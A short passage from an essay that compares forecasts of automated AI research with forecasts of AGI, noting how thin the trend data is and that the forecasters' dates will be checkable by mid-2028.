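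Automated AI research therefore has a clearer product, a better parts list and a far better known setting than AGI. Its tests are more conclusive about engineering than about research, and coding will probably be automated before research judgement, though the two are improving together. Like AGI, it has no precedent, because no field has ever automated its own research. The forecasters have only about a year of trend data from one company, whereas El-Khoury and Kenley had at least a dozen technologies that had already climbed the readiness scale. But anyone will be able to check most of the forecasters' dates by the middle of 2028.
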